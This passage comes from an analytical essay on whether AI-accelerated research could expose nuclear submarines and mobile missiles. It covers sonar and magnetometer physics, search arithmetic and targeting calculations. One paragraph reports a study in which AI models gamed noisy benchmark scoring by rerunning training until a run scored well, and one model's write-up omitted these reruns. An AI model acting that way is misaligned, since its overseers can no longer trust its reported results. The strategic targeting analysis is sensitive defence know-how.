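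Both versions depend on progress accumulating steadily, which it may not. The Cold War search for non-acoustic detection, for example, went on for decades without any publicly known success against missile submarines in the open ocean. A century of research at that rate might add little, or it might produce the one idea that works, and we can't determine which by multiplying years by ten.

### A measured speed-up, in AI research

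The nearest thing to a measurement comes from AI research itself. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the analysis.

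METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company with faster researchers has reason to buy more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress in AI software requires both ideas and experiments to test them. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so doubling or tripling the rate at which researchers find better methods takes four to nine times the labour. After allowing for the easiest ideas being found first, she reaches a very uncertain estimate of tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about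 twelvefold.

On her figures, making researchers ten times faster has made progress only about twice as fast. Even in the model Tadepalli uses, which gives research labour slightly more weight than computing, tenfold progress with no extra computing would need about 66 times the labour. AI research is also an easy case, because its experiments run on computers. An undersea sensing programme needs ships, instruments and time at sea, so the same increase in thinking speed would probably speed it up less.

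### What a cheap idea is worth

Generous and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't rely on past trends. Suppose that breaking a code requires six experts from different branches of mathematics, each paid $20,000 a month. The team costs $1.44 million a year and, if it is very efficient, produces one promising idea in that time. An AI system can generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each candidate costs 30 cents, so the team's annual budget would buy 4.8 million of them. A machine candidate is better value as long as its chance of success is more than about one five-millionth of the human idea's.

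The argument works only if checking a candidate costs almost nothing. Let *h* be the cost of producing a human idea, *m* the cost of producing a machine candidate, and *v* the cost of checking either one. It is better to try the machine candidate if its chance of success divided by the human idea's exceeds (*m* + *v*)/(*h* + *v*). With the figures above, this threshold rises steeply as checking becomes more expensive.

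| Cost of checking one candidate | Example | Chance of success a machine candidate needs, relative to the human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An instant test by computer | 1 in 4.8 million |
| $1 | A longer computer run | 1 in 1.1 million |
| $1,000 | A simple laboratory test | 1 in 1,440 |
| $100,000 | A prototype | 1 in 15 |
| $10 million | A trial at sea | 7 in 8 |

The checking costs are illustrative round numbers. At the bottom of the table, the 30 cents no longer matters, and the machine's ideas have to be nearly as good as the experts'. Generous and colleagues guess that rival states are, or soon will be, generating and evaluating tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology every week. If each one needed a $10 million trial, testing ten thousand would cost $100 billion. The Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion.

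The check also has to be reliable. If it wrongly passes one bad candidate in a hundred, 4.8 million bad candidates produce 48,000 false successes, which someone has to separate from any real success. There may not be one, because candidates from the same model are likely to share its blind spots, and generating millions of variations on a mistaken idea doesn't help.

Generous and colleagues do state the proviso that results must be easy to check. But their examples of problems that meet it include the design of explosive charges and new methods for identifying undersea vehicles, and the second meets it only partly. A programmer can easily test software that picks submarines out of old sonar recordings if someone has already labelled the recordings. But to show that a new kind of sensor works in rough water, against a crew trying to avoid it, researchers would have to test it on a real submarine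 over several seasons.

### Proofs, programs and a faulty test

Mathematical results are the easiest to check reliably, and AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems that Sophie Huiberts, an optimization researcher, calls the biggest in her field. She describes both solutions in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, the standard method for allocating limited resources. The other disproves a conjecture about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, and its proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step.

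In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that Lean, a proof checker, has checked the main result. The proof weakens the old objection that AI can only recombine what people already know, but it doesn't show the same ability in fields without a proof checker. Its most obvious military relevance is to cryptanalysis, which also depends on mathematics.

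Easy scoring alone has not been enough for AI agents to invent fundamentally new methods in AI research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Agents using the best models did far better than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method, and every technique that worked resembled a published one.

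*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI agent had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, but the figure fell to 15 per cent after allowing for its version's slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

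Both models also exploited the randomness in the scoring by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes part of the saving. If a state searched for weapons ideas in this way, a test that overstates the results could be worse than having no test.

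The models also struggled to carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the published method, scored highest by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original result. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Even so, their October results and the November proofs came from the same generation of technology, and the contrast between them supports the view that it matters a great deal how reliably results can be checked.

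### Proteins, alloys and sensors

Protein design falls between mathematics and weapons in how quickly results can be checked, because each design needs a laboratory test, but the test is quick. OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task usually left to specialized biology models. For each of the five targets tested, some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding, though specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11 per cent of the designs bound.

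At that rate, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that bound, if the results were independent. Unlike in the cost argument, AI speeds up science here by proposing a few good designs instead of millions of poor ones, so it can help even where each test costs thousands of dollars. It is unknown whether AI can do this as well for sensors or alloys. Biologists had already collected a large public archive of protein structures and sequences that models could learn from, but the most relevant records of submarines are secret.

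Materials used in weapons also have to pass slow tests. A radar-absorbing coating must withstand heat, rain and repeated flights, and an alloy for a submarine hull must resist fatigue for decades. Engineers can speed up some of these tests but cannot replace all of them with calculation.

The steps that AI cannot shorten limit how much it can speed up a whole programme. Suppose that building prototypes and testing them at sea takes 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a new sensor. If AI made all the other work instantaneous, the programme would be only two and a half times as fast. The tenfold scenario would require the steps that AI cannot shorten to take less than a tenth of the original time. AI could ease this limit by designing better trials or by simulating the ocean well enough to make some trials unnecessary, and a wealthy state could run more trials at once.

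### Could AI slow science down?

Some researchers doubt that AI will speed up science at all. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the numbers of scientists and papers have grown exponentially but breakthroughs have not kept pace. If something other than the number of papers limits progress, a tool that makes papers easier to write could slow science by adding errors and burying good work. They also worry that AI will make accurate predictions from incorrect theories, which would give scientists less reason to replace those theories. For example, an astronomer with a good enough model of the planets' apparent motions might never ask whether the Sun is at the centre.

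The second worry applies less to weapons than to science as a whole. A navy could use a method to find submarines even if nobody understood how it worked. Its commanders might hesitate to rely on the method, though, because they couldn't predict when it would fail.

Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by James Evans and co-authors, who found that scientists who use AI publish more papers, attract more citations and are promoted sooner. But research that used AI covered a narrower set of questions, mostly ones that were already popular. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

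Generous and colleagues also cite evidence for the other side, from Evans's earlier work with Jamshid Sourati. It found that important discoveries in materials came much later, sometimes by more than a decade, when the people who knew the relevant ideas were several acquaintances apart. An AI system that has read both literatures doesn't need those people to meet. This is compatible with Evans's later finding, which concerns how scientists have so far chosen to use AI rather than what it could make possible.

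Other replies to the sceptics rest on the same distinction. Pruet and colleagues report that optimists expect the largest gains when AI systems can connect separate fields, continually recheck published results, and run the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment. On this view, a flood of mediocre papers reflects academic career incentives and the limits of early tools. A weapons laboratory has different incentives because it benefits from working devices rather than publications. It can also apply AI to neglected questions and give it secret data that no university could use, such as decades of a navy's own recordings.

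## Could submarines at sea be found?

Navies look for submerged submarines mainly by listening, because sound travels much further through seawater than light or radio waves do. To threaten a whole fleet of ballistic missile submarines, an opponent would have to pick out very faint signals, search millions of square kilometres of ocean and track every boat until the attack. AI helps most with picking out the signals and much less with the size of the ocean, which is the larger obstacle to finding the quietest boats.

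### The sonar equation

The sonar equation adds up, in decibels, everything that makes a submarine easier or harder to hear. Adding 10 decibels multiplies the power of a sound by ten, and adding 6 multiplies it by about four. For passive sonar, which only listens, the equation is:

*SE* = *SL* − *TL* − *NL* + *AG* − *DT*

*SE* is the signal excess. When it is above zero, the sonar detects the boat more often than not.

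| Term | What it measures | Could AI improve it for the searcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Source level (*SL*) | How loud the submarine is | No. It depends on the boat, and AI may help its designers make it quieter |
| Transmission loss (*TL*) | How much the sound weakens on its way | No, but better ocean models could show where to put sensors |
| Noise level (*NL*) | Background sound from waves, ships and animals | No |
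| Array gain (*AG*) | The benefit of combining many underwater microphones | Partly, though large gains need longer arrays |
| Detection threshold (*DT*) | How far the signal must stand out before the searcher can trust it | Yes |

Transmission loss depends mainly on distance. In open water, sound spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius, so the loss at *r* metres is 20 log₁₀ *r* decibels. Doubling the distance adds 20 log₁₀ 2, or 6 decibels, of loss. A searcher who gains 6 decibels from any term in the equation can hear the same boat from twice as far away.

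Suppose that a boat's source level is 120 decibels, the noise level is 70, the array gain is 15 and the threshold is 5. The sound can lose 60 decibels before the signal excess reaches zero, which happens at 1,000 metres. A 6-decibel improvement in processing would increase this detection range to 2,000 metres. Making the boat 20 decibels quieter instead would cut it to 100 metres, which is less than the length of a missile submarine. These are round numbers, but ranges this short do occur. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* did in the Atlantic in 2009.

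The 6-decibel rule often fails in the ocean. In shallow water, the surface and the seabed trap sound, so it spreads more like a widening cylinder, and 6 decibels could in theory quadruple the range. But the seabed also absorbs sound unevenly. East of Hainan, the Chinese island with a major submarine base, a small change of direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Under the spherical rule, that would change the range by a factor of 10 to 30. *Climate change and military power*, a 2024 paper, argues that warming will also alter how sound travels underwater and so affect how well submarines can hide.

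The equation for active sonar subtracts the transmission loss twice, once for the outgoing pulse and once for the echo, and adds a term for how strongly the submarine reflects sound. Doubling the range therefore takes 12 decibels instead of 6. Because the pulse reaches the submarine after only one trip, the submarine can usually hear the sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and can turn aside. Absorbent hull coatings weaken the echo further. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of the Yellow Sea in which the range of one active sonar varied between 3.5 and 5 kilometres with the season and the sonar's depth.

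### What AI can improve

A search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms every hour. Searchers therefore set the detection threshold high and miss some real submarines. An AI system that distinguished submarines from noise more accurately could let them lower the threshold without adding false alarms.

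Listening for longer also lowers the detection threshold, but slowly. A simple detector that measures total sound energy must listen about 16 times as long to detect a sound 6 decibels quieter. Five minutes of listening would become 80, and a submarine moving at 5 knots would travel about 12 kilometres in that time.

Once sonar has detected something, the searcher has to classify it as a submarine, a fishing boat or a whale. Neural networks are good at this kind of classification when they have enough labelled examples, and they can also help an analyst handle more data. Australia, Britain and the United States plan to cooperate on AI for the P-8A patrol aircraft, which drops large numbers of floating sonar buoys, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

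AI could help more by combining data from many sensors. A sensor that reports only whether it has detected a submarine can send a very short message, but this discards faint signals that would have been significant when combined. Pooling the raw data first detects weaker targets and produces fewer false tracks. However, it requires sending far more data, which is difficult underwater and gives the opponent communication links to jam or cut.

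Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, finds that neural networks work best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing. Published systems still perform worse as the signal gets weaker relative to background noise, and nobody has comprehensively tested how well they work as ocean conditions change. He doubts that new processing can make up for quieter submarines. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reaches a similar judgement about quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is incremental.

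The opponent can use AI too. A navy that listens to its own coastal waters all year can collect more training data than a visiting navy that must stay hidden. AI-generated sounds could make decoys more convincing, although Stefanick expects only a modest benefit because recordings of real submarines already work well.

### The magnetic field

The distortion that a steel submarine causes in the Earth's magnetic field doesn't depend on its speed or depth, but beyond a few boat lengths it falls with the cube of distance. Halving the smallest distortion that a sensor can detect therefore extends its range by only 26 per cent. Coy (2025) points out in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* that a tenfold improvement slightly more than doubles the range. Multiplying the range by ten requires a thousandfold improvement.

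Stefanick says present magnetic detectors work at about 1,000 metres and cites claims that quantum magnetometers could reach 6 kilometres. A submarine's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector 6 kilometres away would have to pick out a distortion 216 times smaller than it would at 1,000 metres.

Recent trials show that the sensors are improving, but most were not attempts to find submarines. The Star's *China unveils drone-mounted quantum device for submarine detection in South China Sea* (2025) describes a Chinese sensor that hung from a drone on a 20-metre cable to keep it away from the drone's magnetic noise. Researchers used it to map the magnetic field over an area of 400 by 300 metres off Weihai, in northern China, and reported no submarine target. The sensor's design sensitivity was 8 picotesla (trillionths of a tesla), but after correction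 the survey was accurate only to 849 picotesla. They designed the sensor for low latitudes such as the South China Sea, where older types have blind spots, but Weihai is much farther north.

Australian Defence Magazine's *Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a sensor from the Australian company QuantX Labs detected an underwater shipwreck from an airborne drone. This came closer to the military task, showing that a drone can carry a sensor good enough to find a large object underwater. But a wreck stays in one place, so a drone can survey it repeatedly, while a missile submarine moves and may be much deeper.

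Most of the other trials tested navigation, in which a vehicle finds its position by comparing the magnetic field with a map. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025) describes air and ground trials of a Q-CTRL sensor with a sensitivity better than 0.08 picotesla over one hertz of bandwidth. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) lists further flights on a military transport aircraft and a mid-sized drone. The Royal Navy (2025) reported the first sea trial of a University of Sussex magnetometer, also for navigation. Magnetic navigation could help missile submarines stay hidden, because satellite navigation doesn't work underwater.

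Suppose that a submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field by 1,000 picotesla at 1 kilometre, or about one part in 50,000. The table gives the range at which a searcher could detect it with these sensitivities.

| Smallest distortion the searcher can pick out | Comparison | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 picotesla | Close to the accuracy of the Weihai survey | 1 km |
| 100 picotesla | Ten times better | 2.2 km |
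| 8 picotesla | Design sensitivity of the Weihai sensor | 5 km |
| 1 picotesla | A thousand times better than the first row | 10 km |
| 0.08 picotesla | Q-CTRL's sensor | 23 km |

The ranges in the lower rows are achievable only if the sensor itself limits detection, but at sea the limit is often background magnetic noise. Seawater conducts electricity, so waves moving it through the Earth's magnetic field create magnetic fields of their own, which can reach roughly 1,000 picotesla near the surface in heavy swell. Magnetic rocks and activity in the upper atmosphere add more noise. If 100 picotesla of this noise remained after processing, even a perfect sensor could detect a submarine only within about 2 kilometres.

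AI could help reduce natural noise. A second magnetometer far from the target can measure changes that affect both sensors, and software can subtract them. Better maps and wave models would remove more of the noise. But a more sensitive system would be easier to fool, because a decoy would need to produce only a very weak field. Coy concludes that quantum magnetometers may improve detection but are unlikely to destabilise deterrence.

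### Wakes, light, heat and gravity

A moving submarine leaves turbulence and slow internal waves, which can reach the surface and change the pattern of small ripples that a radar satellite records. Chinese researchers have recently modelled this effect. Like published American results, theirs show that it weakens sharply when the submarine goes slower or deeper or when the wind rises. A missile submarine can patrol slowly at depth for weeks, but an attack submarine chasing it through shallow water may be unable to go slow or deep. Radar could therefore be more useful for protecting missile submarines, by revealing their pursuers, than for finding them.

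A laser can be used to search for the submarine itself. Green light loses about 5 per cent of its strength with each metre of fairly clear seawater. For a boat 100 metres down, only about one part in 28,000 of the light would return, even if the hull reflected all of it. At 200 metres, it would be one part in 800 million. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a 2-kilowatt laser to put three pulses on a submarine 10 metres wide as it passed over. That is enough for only a single line, and sweeping a strip 10 kilometres wide, with lines 10 metres apart, would take a thousand times as much power. Clouds would still block the beam, and they cover 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

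Some plankton glow when disturbed, so a submarine can leave a trail of light. An aircraft could see the trail only at night, in waters with enough plankton, and when the submarine is near the surface, because water dims the glow just as it dims a laser.

A submarine's reactor also warms the sea. If a submarine releases 50 megawatts of waste heat at 5 knots into a wake as wide as its hull, the water warms by about 0.04°C, and less as the wake spreads. The warm water rises only until it meets water of the same density, which may be far below the surface. A sensor inside the wake has a better chance of detecting the heat than a satellite does, but it must be close to the submarine.

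Army Recognition's *China works on quantum gravity sensor to detect US nuclear submarines* describes a superconducting instrument, recently demonstrated outside the laboratory, meant to sense a submarine's mass. This is difficult because a submerged submarine must weigh the same as the water it displaces to avoid sinking or rising, so it barely changes the gravity around it. The only signal comes from the uneven distribution of weight inside the hull, and it weakens quickly with distance.

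### Searching ten million square kilometres

The difficulty of a search depends on how much sea the searcher covers in an hour, which is its speed multiplied by its sweep width (twice the detection range, since the sensor covers both sides). Stefanick assumes an attack submarine that moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects every boat within 10 kilometres. Its sweep width is 20 kilometres, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. It would take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, to cover 10 million square kilometres once.

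Covering the area once is not enough, because the target may move into water that the searcher has already checked. If *N* searchers with sweep width *W* and speed *v* search an area *A* at random for a time *t*, the chance of finding a given boat is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*NWvt*/*A*)

A 95 per cent chance of finding a submarine requires about three times the effort of a single complete sweep. The table shows how many searchers would be needed for that within one day across 10 million square kilometres, assuming perfect detection within range and no false alarms.

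| Searcher | Sweep width | Speed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack submarine with passive sonar | 20 km | 10 km/h | 6,240 |
| Small underwater drone | 2 km | 5 km/h | 125,000 |
| Aircraft with a magnetometer like those in use | 2 km | 400 km/h | 1,560 |
| Aircraft with a magnetometer a thousand times as sensitive, and no natural noise | 20 km | 400 km/h | 156 |

The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022. A 6-decibel gain from AI would double each submarine's sweep width and halve the number needed to 3,120. Even with a 20-decibel gain, the number needed would be above 600. The last row is more worrying, because keeping 156 aircraft in the air all day would be expensive but conceivable, if anyone could remove the natural magnetic noise and if the opponent let the aircraft fly.

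Fixed sensors benefit more from longer range, because each one covers a circle whose area grows with the square of its radius. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take at least 32,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, 8,000 with a range of 20 kilometres, or about 320 with a range of 100 kilometres. SOSUS, the American listening network, covered large parts of two oceans with far fewer installations because Soviet submarines were noisy.

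Sonar seems unable to detect today's submarines from 100 kilometres away. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated the ranges at which American sonar could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, between Japan's southern islands. A large seabed array covering many frequencies would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 52 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 89. An array towed by a ship would detect the slow one at only 1 to 3 kilometres. American submarines are probably quieter, which would shorten these ranges.

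A country can also enlarge the area an enemy must search by arming its submarines with longer-range missiles, which can hit the same targets from more of the ocean. Doubling the area doubles the number of searchers needed. US missile submarines can operate across tens of millions of square kilometres, so 10 million is a cautious estimate of their search area.

### From one contact to a whole fleet

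A single detection soon loses its value. An hour after the searcher loses contact, a submarine moving at 5 knots can be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres. After a day, the circle covers about 155,000 square kilometres. The searcher must either follow the submarine or detect it again before the circle grows too large to search.

It is difficult to follow a submarine using passive sonar because the sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. The pursuer has to manoeuvre and compare directions to estimate the distance, which it can do reliably only if it is quieter or faster than its target. The US Navy had this advantage in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such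 an advantage over Russia or China.

Drones could in theory follow a submarine in relays. Since nobody knows which way the submarine will go, they would have to be spread across its whole patrol area. If each drone can signal to the next over no more than 10 kilometres without revealing itself, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus replacements. If they could signal over 100 kilometres, 1,000 might be enough, so a breakthrough in quiet underwater communication could matter as much as a better sensor.

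An opponent that could attach a beacon to each submarine would not need to search for them. But the beacon's signal would have to be strong enough for the opponent to detect, so the submarine's owner could probably detect it too. Divers or robots can also inspect the hull for beacons before a patrol.

A disarming strike requires all of this for every boat at the same moment, with weapons close enough to strike before the survivors can fire. A system that could usually locate most of the submarines would be very useful in a long war, when a navy could sink them one by one, but it would not be enough for a disarming strike, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation of finding eight boats.

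### Protected home waters

China and Russia keep most of their missile submarines in bastions, nearby seas that their own ships, aircraft and sensors can guard. Each country's likely patrol waters cover about 3 million square kilometres. Stefanick calculates that ten American attack submarines searching such an area for five missile submarines would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five within 60 days, and a 77 per cent chance within 180 days. This assumes the searchers already know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in.

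That calculation leaves out the defender's own search for the intruder. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely in any given hour to detect the intruder as the intruder is to detect the missile submarine, the defender has a 75% chance of making the first detection. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its pursuer past a line of seabed microphones.

Active sonar suits this task because the defender doesn't need to hide. The defender can put loud transmitters in a few places and silent receivers in many others, so an intruding submarine can locate the transmitters but not the receivers. Russia has been building a seabed system called Harmony, and in 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Remote-controlled mines add to the danger for intruding submarines.

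Noise and decoys can slow the search further. In the Barents Sea, shipping has recently raised background noise by about 10 decibels a decade. Under the spherical rule, a 10-decibel rise cuts passive sonar range to about a third. A defender can also add noise deliberately. A Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat-V, that can imitate a submarine and travel more than 1,400 kilometres, though it is unclear whether the drone is in service. In shallow water, distant sounds lose the high frequencies that would help a searcher tell such a decoy from a real submarine.

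### Whose submarines?

Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. All three factors differ among the five largest nuclear-armed navies. The American, Russian and Chinese entries below draw on Stefanick.

| Fleet | Patrol waters | Noise | Main exposure |
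|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific | Probably the quietest in the world | A new principle of detection |
| Britain | Open ocean, chiefly the Atlantic | Very quiet | Pursuit of the one boat on patrol from its port |
| France | Open ocean, chiefly the Atlantic | Very quiet | Pursuit from port, with usually one boat on patrol |
| Russia | Barents, Kara and Okhotsk Seas | Newest boats close to American levels | Attack submarines that enter the protected waters |
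| China | South China, East China and Yellow Seas, and the Bohai Gulf | Louder, by a disputed amount | Attack submarines, and narrow exits to the Pacific |

The judgements about noise rest on little public evidence. In 2021 an American general called Russia's Severodvinsk attack submarine nearly as quiet as American boats, and US naval intelligence had earlier assessed the Borei missile submarines as only slightly noisier than the Severodvinsk class. In 2009 the same office rated China's Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Cold War Akula submarines. Chinese sources have claimed that the Jin was about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, and later versions of the Jin are probably quieter. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States could not count on finding China's missile submarines once a crisis had begun, and should follow each one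 from the start of its patrol.

An opponent that follows a submarine from port does not have to search the open ocean, so the vast areas in the coverage table protect Britain and France less than they seem to. The opponent would need to pick up only one boat as it left a known base. Both countries can guard the approaches to their bases, and a pursuer would still have to follow a very quiet submarine for weeks. But AI that improved short-range tracking could threaten a fleet with one boat at sea long before it threatened the American fleet.

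### Will the oceans become transparent?

The best-known argument that submarines will become detectable is *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by the Australian scientists Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues. They considered the science that might be available by the 2050s and judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by then, and that avoiding detection might become impossible. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020), a co-author's account, stresses that "likely" had a specific meaning in the study and that scientific progress is never linear.

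*Fluid Foundations* argues that the spread of marine sensors, increasingly driven by civilian needs such as climate research, risks making the ocean more transparent than ever. According to an article from City St George's, University of London, this could happen by the 2030s, with AI combining data from ships, aircraft, drones, satellites and seabed internet cables used as microphones. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, expects the growing number of underwater drones to make American missile submarines vulnerable. Cables are a serious possibility because they already cross the oceans and have power and communications, which removes much of the cost of building a fixed network. However, they would still have to detect the submarine's sound, and their owners may not let a foreign navy use them.

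Governments are taking the possibility seriously. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* cites a 2025 US intelligence assessment that China and Russia are investing in quantum magnetometers and gravity sensors. Investment shows only that a state thinks a technology might work or fears that a rival's will. The Cold War search for non-acoustic ways to detect submarines also attracted plenty of investment.

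The newest detailed assessments, however, suggest that submarines will remain hard to find. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and thinks new technology will help protect them sooner than it helps hunt them. Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy argued that jamming, decoys and the number of drones required would probably defeat an attempt to track submarines by using AI to combine sonar, magnetic, satellite and intelligence data.

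The two sides disagree less about the next 20 years than their conclusions suggest, since Bradbury and colleagues were writing about the 2050s. They disagree more about countermeasures. Stefanick's case is strongest for a search of the open ocean, which his calculations show to be impractical even with assumptions that favour the searcher. His case does less to rule out detection through a discovery that nobody has described, because he and Sanchez could assess only known technologies.

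Faster science would bring the two timescales closer. If research on undersea sensing doubled its pace from 2027, the knowledge that Bradbury and colleagues expected by 2055 would be available by about 2041, within Stefanick's 20 years. The searcher would still need years to turn that knowledge into a working sensor network, and the submarine's owner could use the same research to find countermeasures.

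## Could land-based missiles be destroyed before launch, or missiles intercepted in flight?

Land-based missiles are easier to find than submarines because satellites can see the ground. An attacker already knows where an opponent's silos are, and mobile launchers mostly travel on roads that satellites can watch. Better sensors and faster analysis could make these missiles more vulnerable before launch. Intercepting them in flight is harder because a defence has only minutes to act over thousands of kilometres, and research could solve only some of the defence's problems.

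### Silos and garrisons

Silos offer little protection against accurate warheads. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 per cent chance, provided their failures are independent. An attacker that aimed 800 such warheads at the 400 American silos could expect about four missiles to survive. Its chance of destroying all 400 would be only 2 per cent.

A government may not have time to launch its silo-based missiles before an attack lands. The blogger pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missiles fired from a submarine near the coast can reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a reply.

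Accurate warheads can also be less powerful. Lieber and Press have argued that precise nuclear strikes could produce almost no fallout and so kill far fewer people. If so, accuracy weakens one of the political restraints on a first strike, besides making the strike more likely to work.

Mobile launchers are hard to find only when they are out on patrol. Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, pimpale notes, so a surprise attacker would already know where most of them were. Ukraine has shown that unprotected forces at a known base can be vulnerable. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes an attack that Ukraine's security service planned for 18 months, in which small drones hidden in cargo trucks hit 40 Russian aircraft, including strategic bombers. A government that fears an attack can send its launchers out on patrol, and the attacker then has to search for them.

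### A circle that grows with time

A mobile launcher can keep driving between the last time a satellite sees it and the moment a warhead arrives. This delay includes the time needed to recognise the launcher, decide to fire and fly to the target. If the launcher drives at speed *v* for a delay *t*, it can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 50 km/h for 30 minutes, the circle has a radius of 25 kilometres and covers about 2,000 square kilometres, and doubling the delay quadruples that area.

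In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to cover such a circle. He assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy any launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. The attacker has to cover the whole circle where roads are dense, with each warhead covering about 16.5 square kilometres after allowing for overlap, but only has to cover the roads where they are sparse. The table applies his method to a launcher moving at 50 km/h, using the average road density he gives for China.

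| Time from last sighting to impact | Area of the circle | Warheads needed, average roads | Warheads needed, dense roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7,850 km² | 232 | 475 |
| 30 minutes | 1,960 km² | 58 | 119 |
| 14 minutes | 428 km² | 13 | 26 |
| 5 minutes | 55 km² | 2 | 4 |

Li assumed that a submarine-launched missile would take 14 minutes to fly 4,000 kilometres. If analysts and commanders needed another 16 minutes to confirm a sighting and decide to fire, AI that did their work instantly would cut the delay from 30 minutes to 14, and the number of warheads needed by more than three-quarters. To reach the bottom row, the attacker would need to fire from much closer or send the warheads new target positions in flight.

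### What satellites and automated analysis change

Cameras on satellites cannot see through cloud or, in most cases, darkness. Radar can, but its weaknesses depend on how it operates. In imaging mode, a radar satellite combines echoes received along its orbit into a detailed picture, which works well for stationary objects but covers a limited area. In moving-target mode, it detects vehicles by the slight change their motion causes in the echo's frequency. This mode covers more ground but misses anything parked. The system Li considered would lose a launcher that slowed below 2.4 km/h. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that people have overestimated what these sensors can do because they neglected such limits.

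More satellites would allow more frequent observations, leaving a launcher less time to move between them. If satellites observe a launcher every 30 minutes, it can be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres at the next observation. Observing it every minute reduces that area to about 2 square kilometres, where few other vehicles are likely to resemble it.

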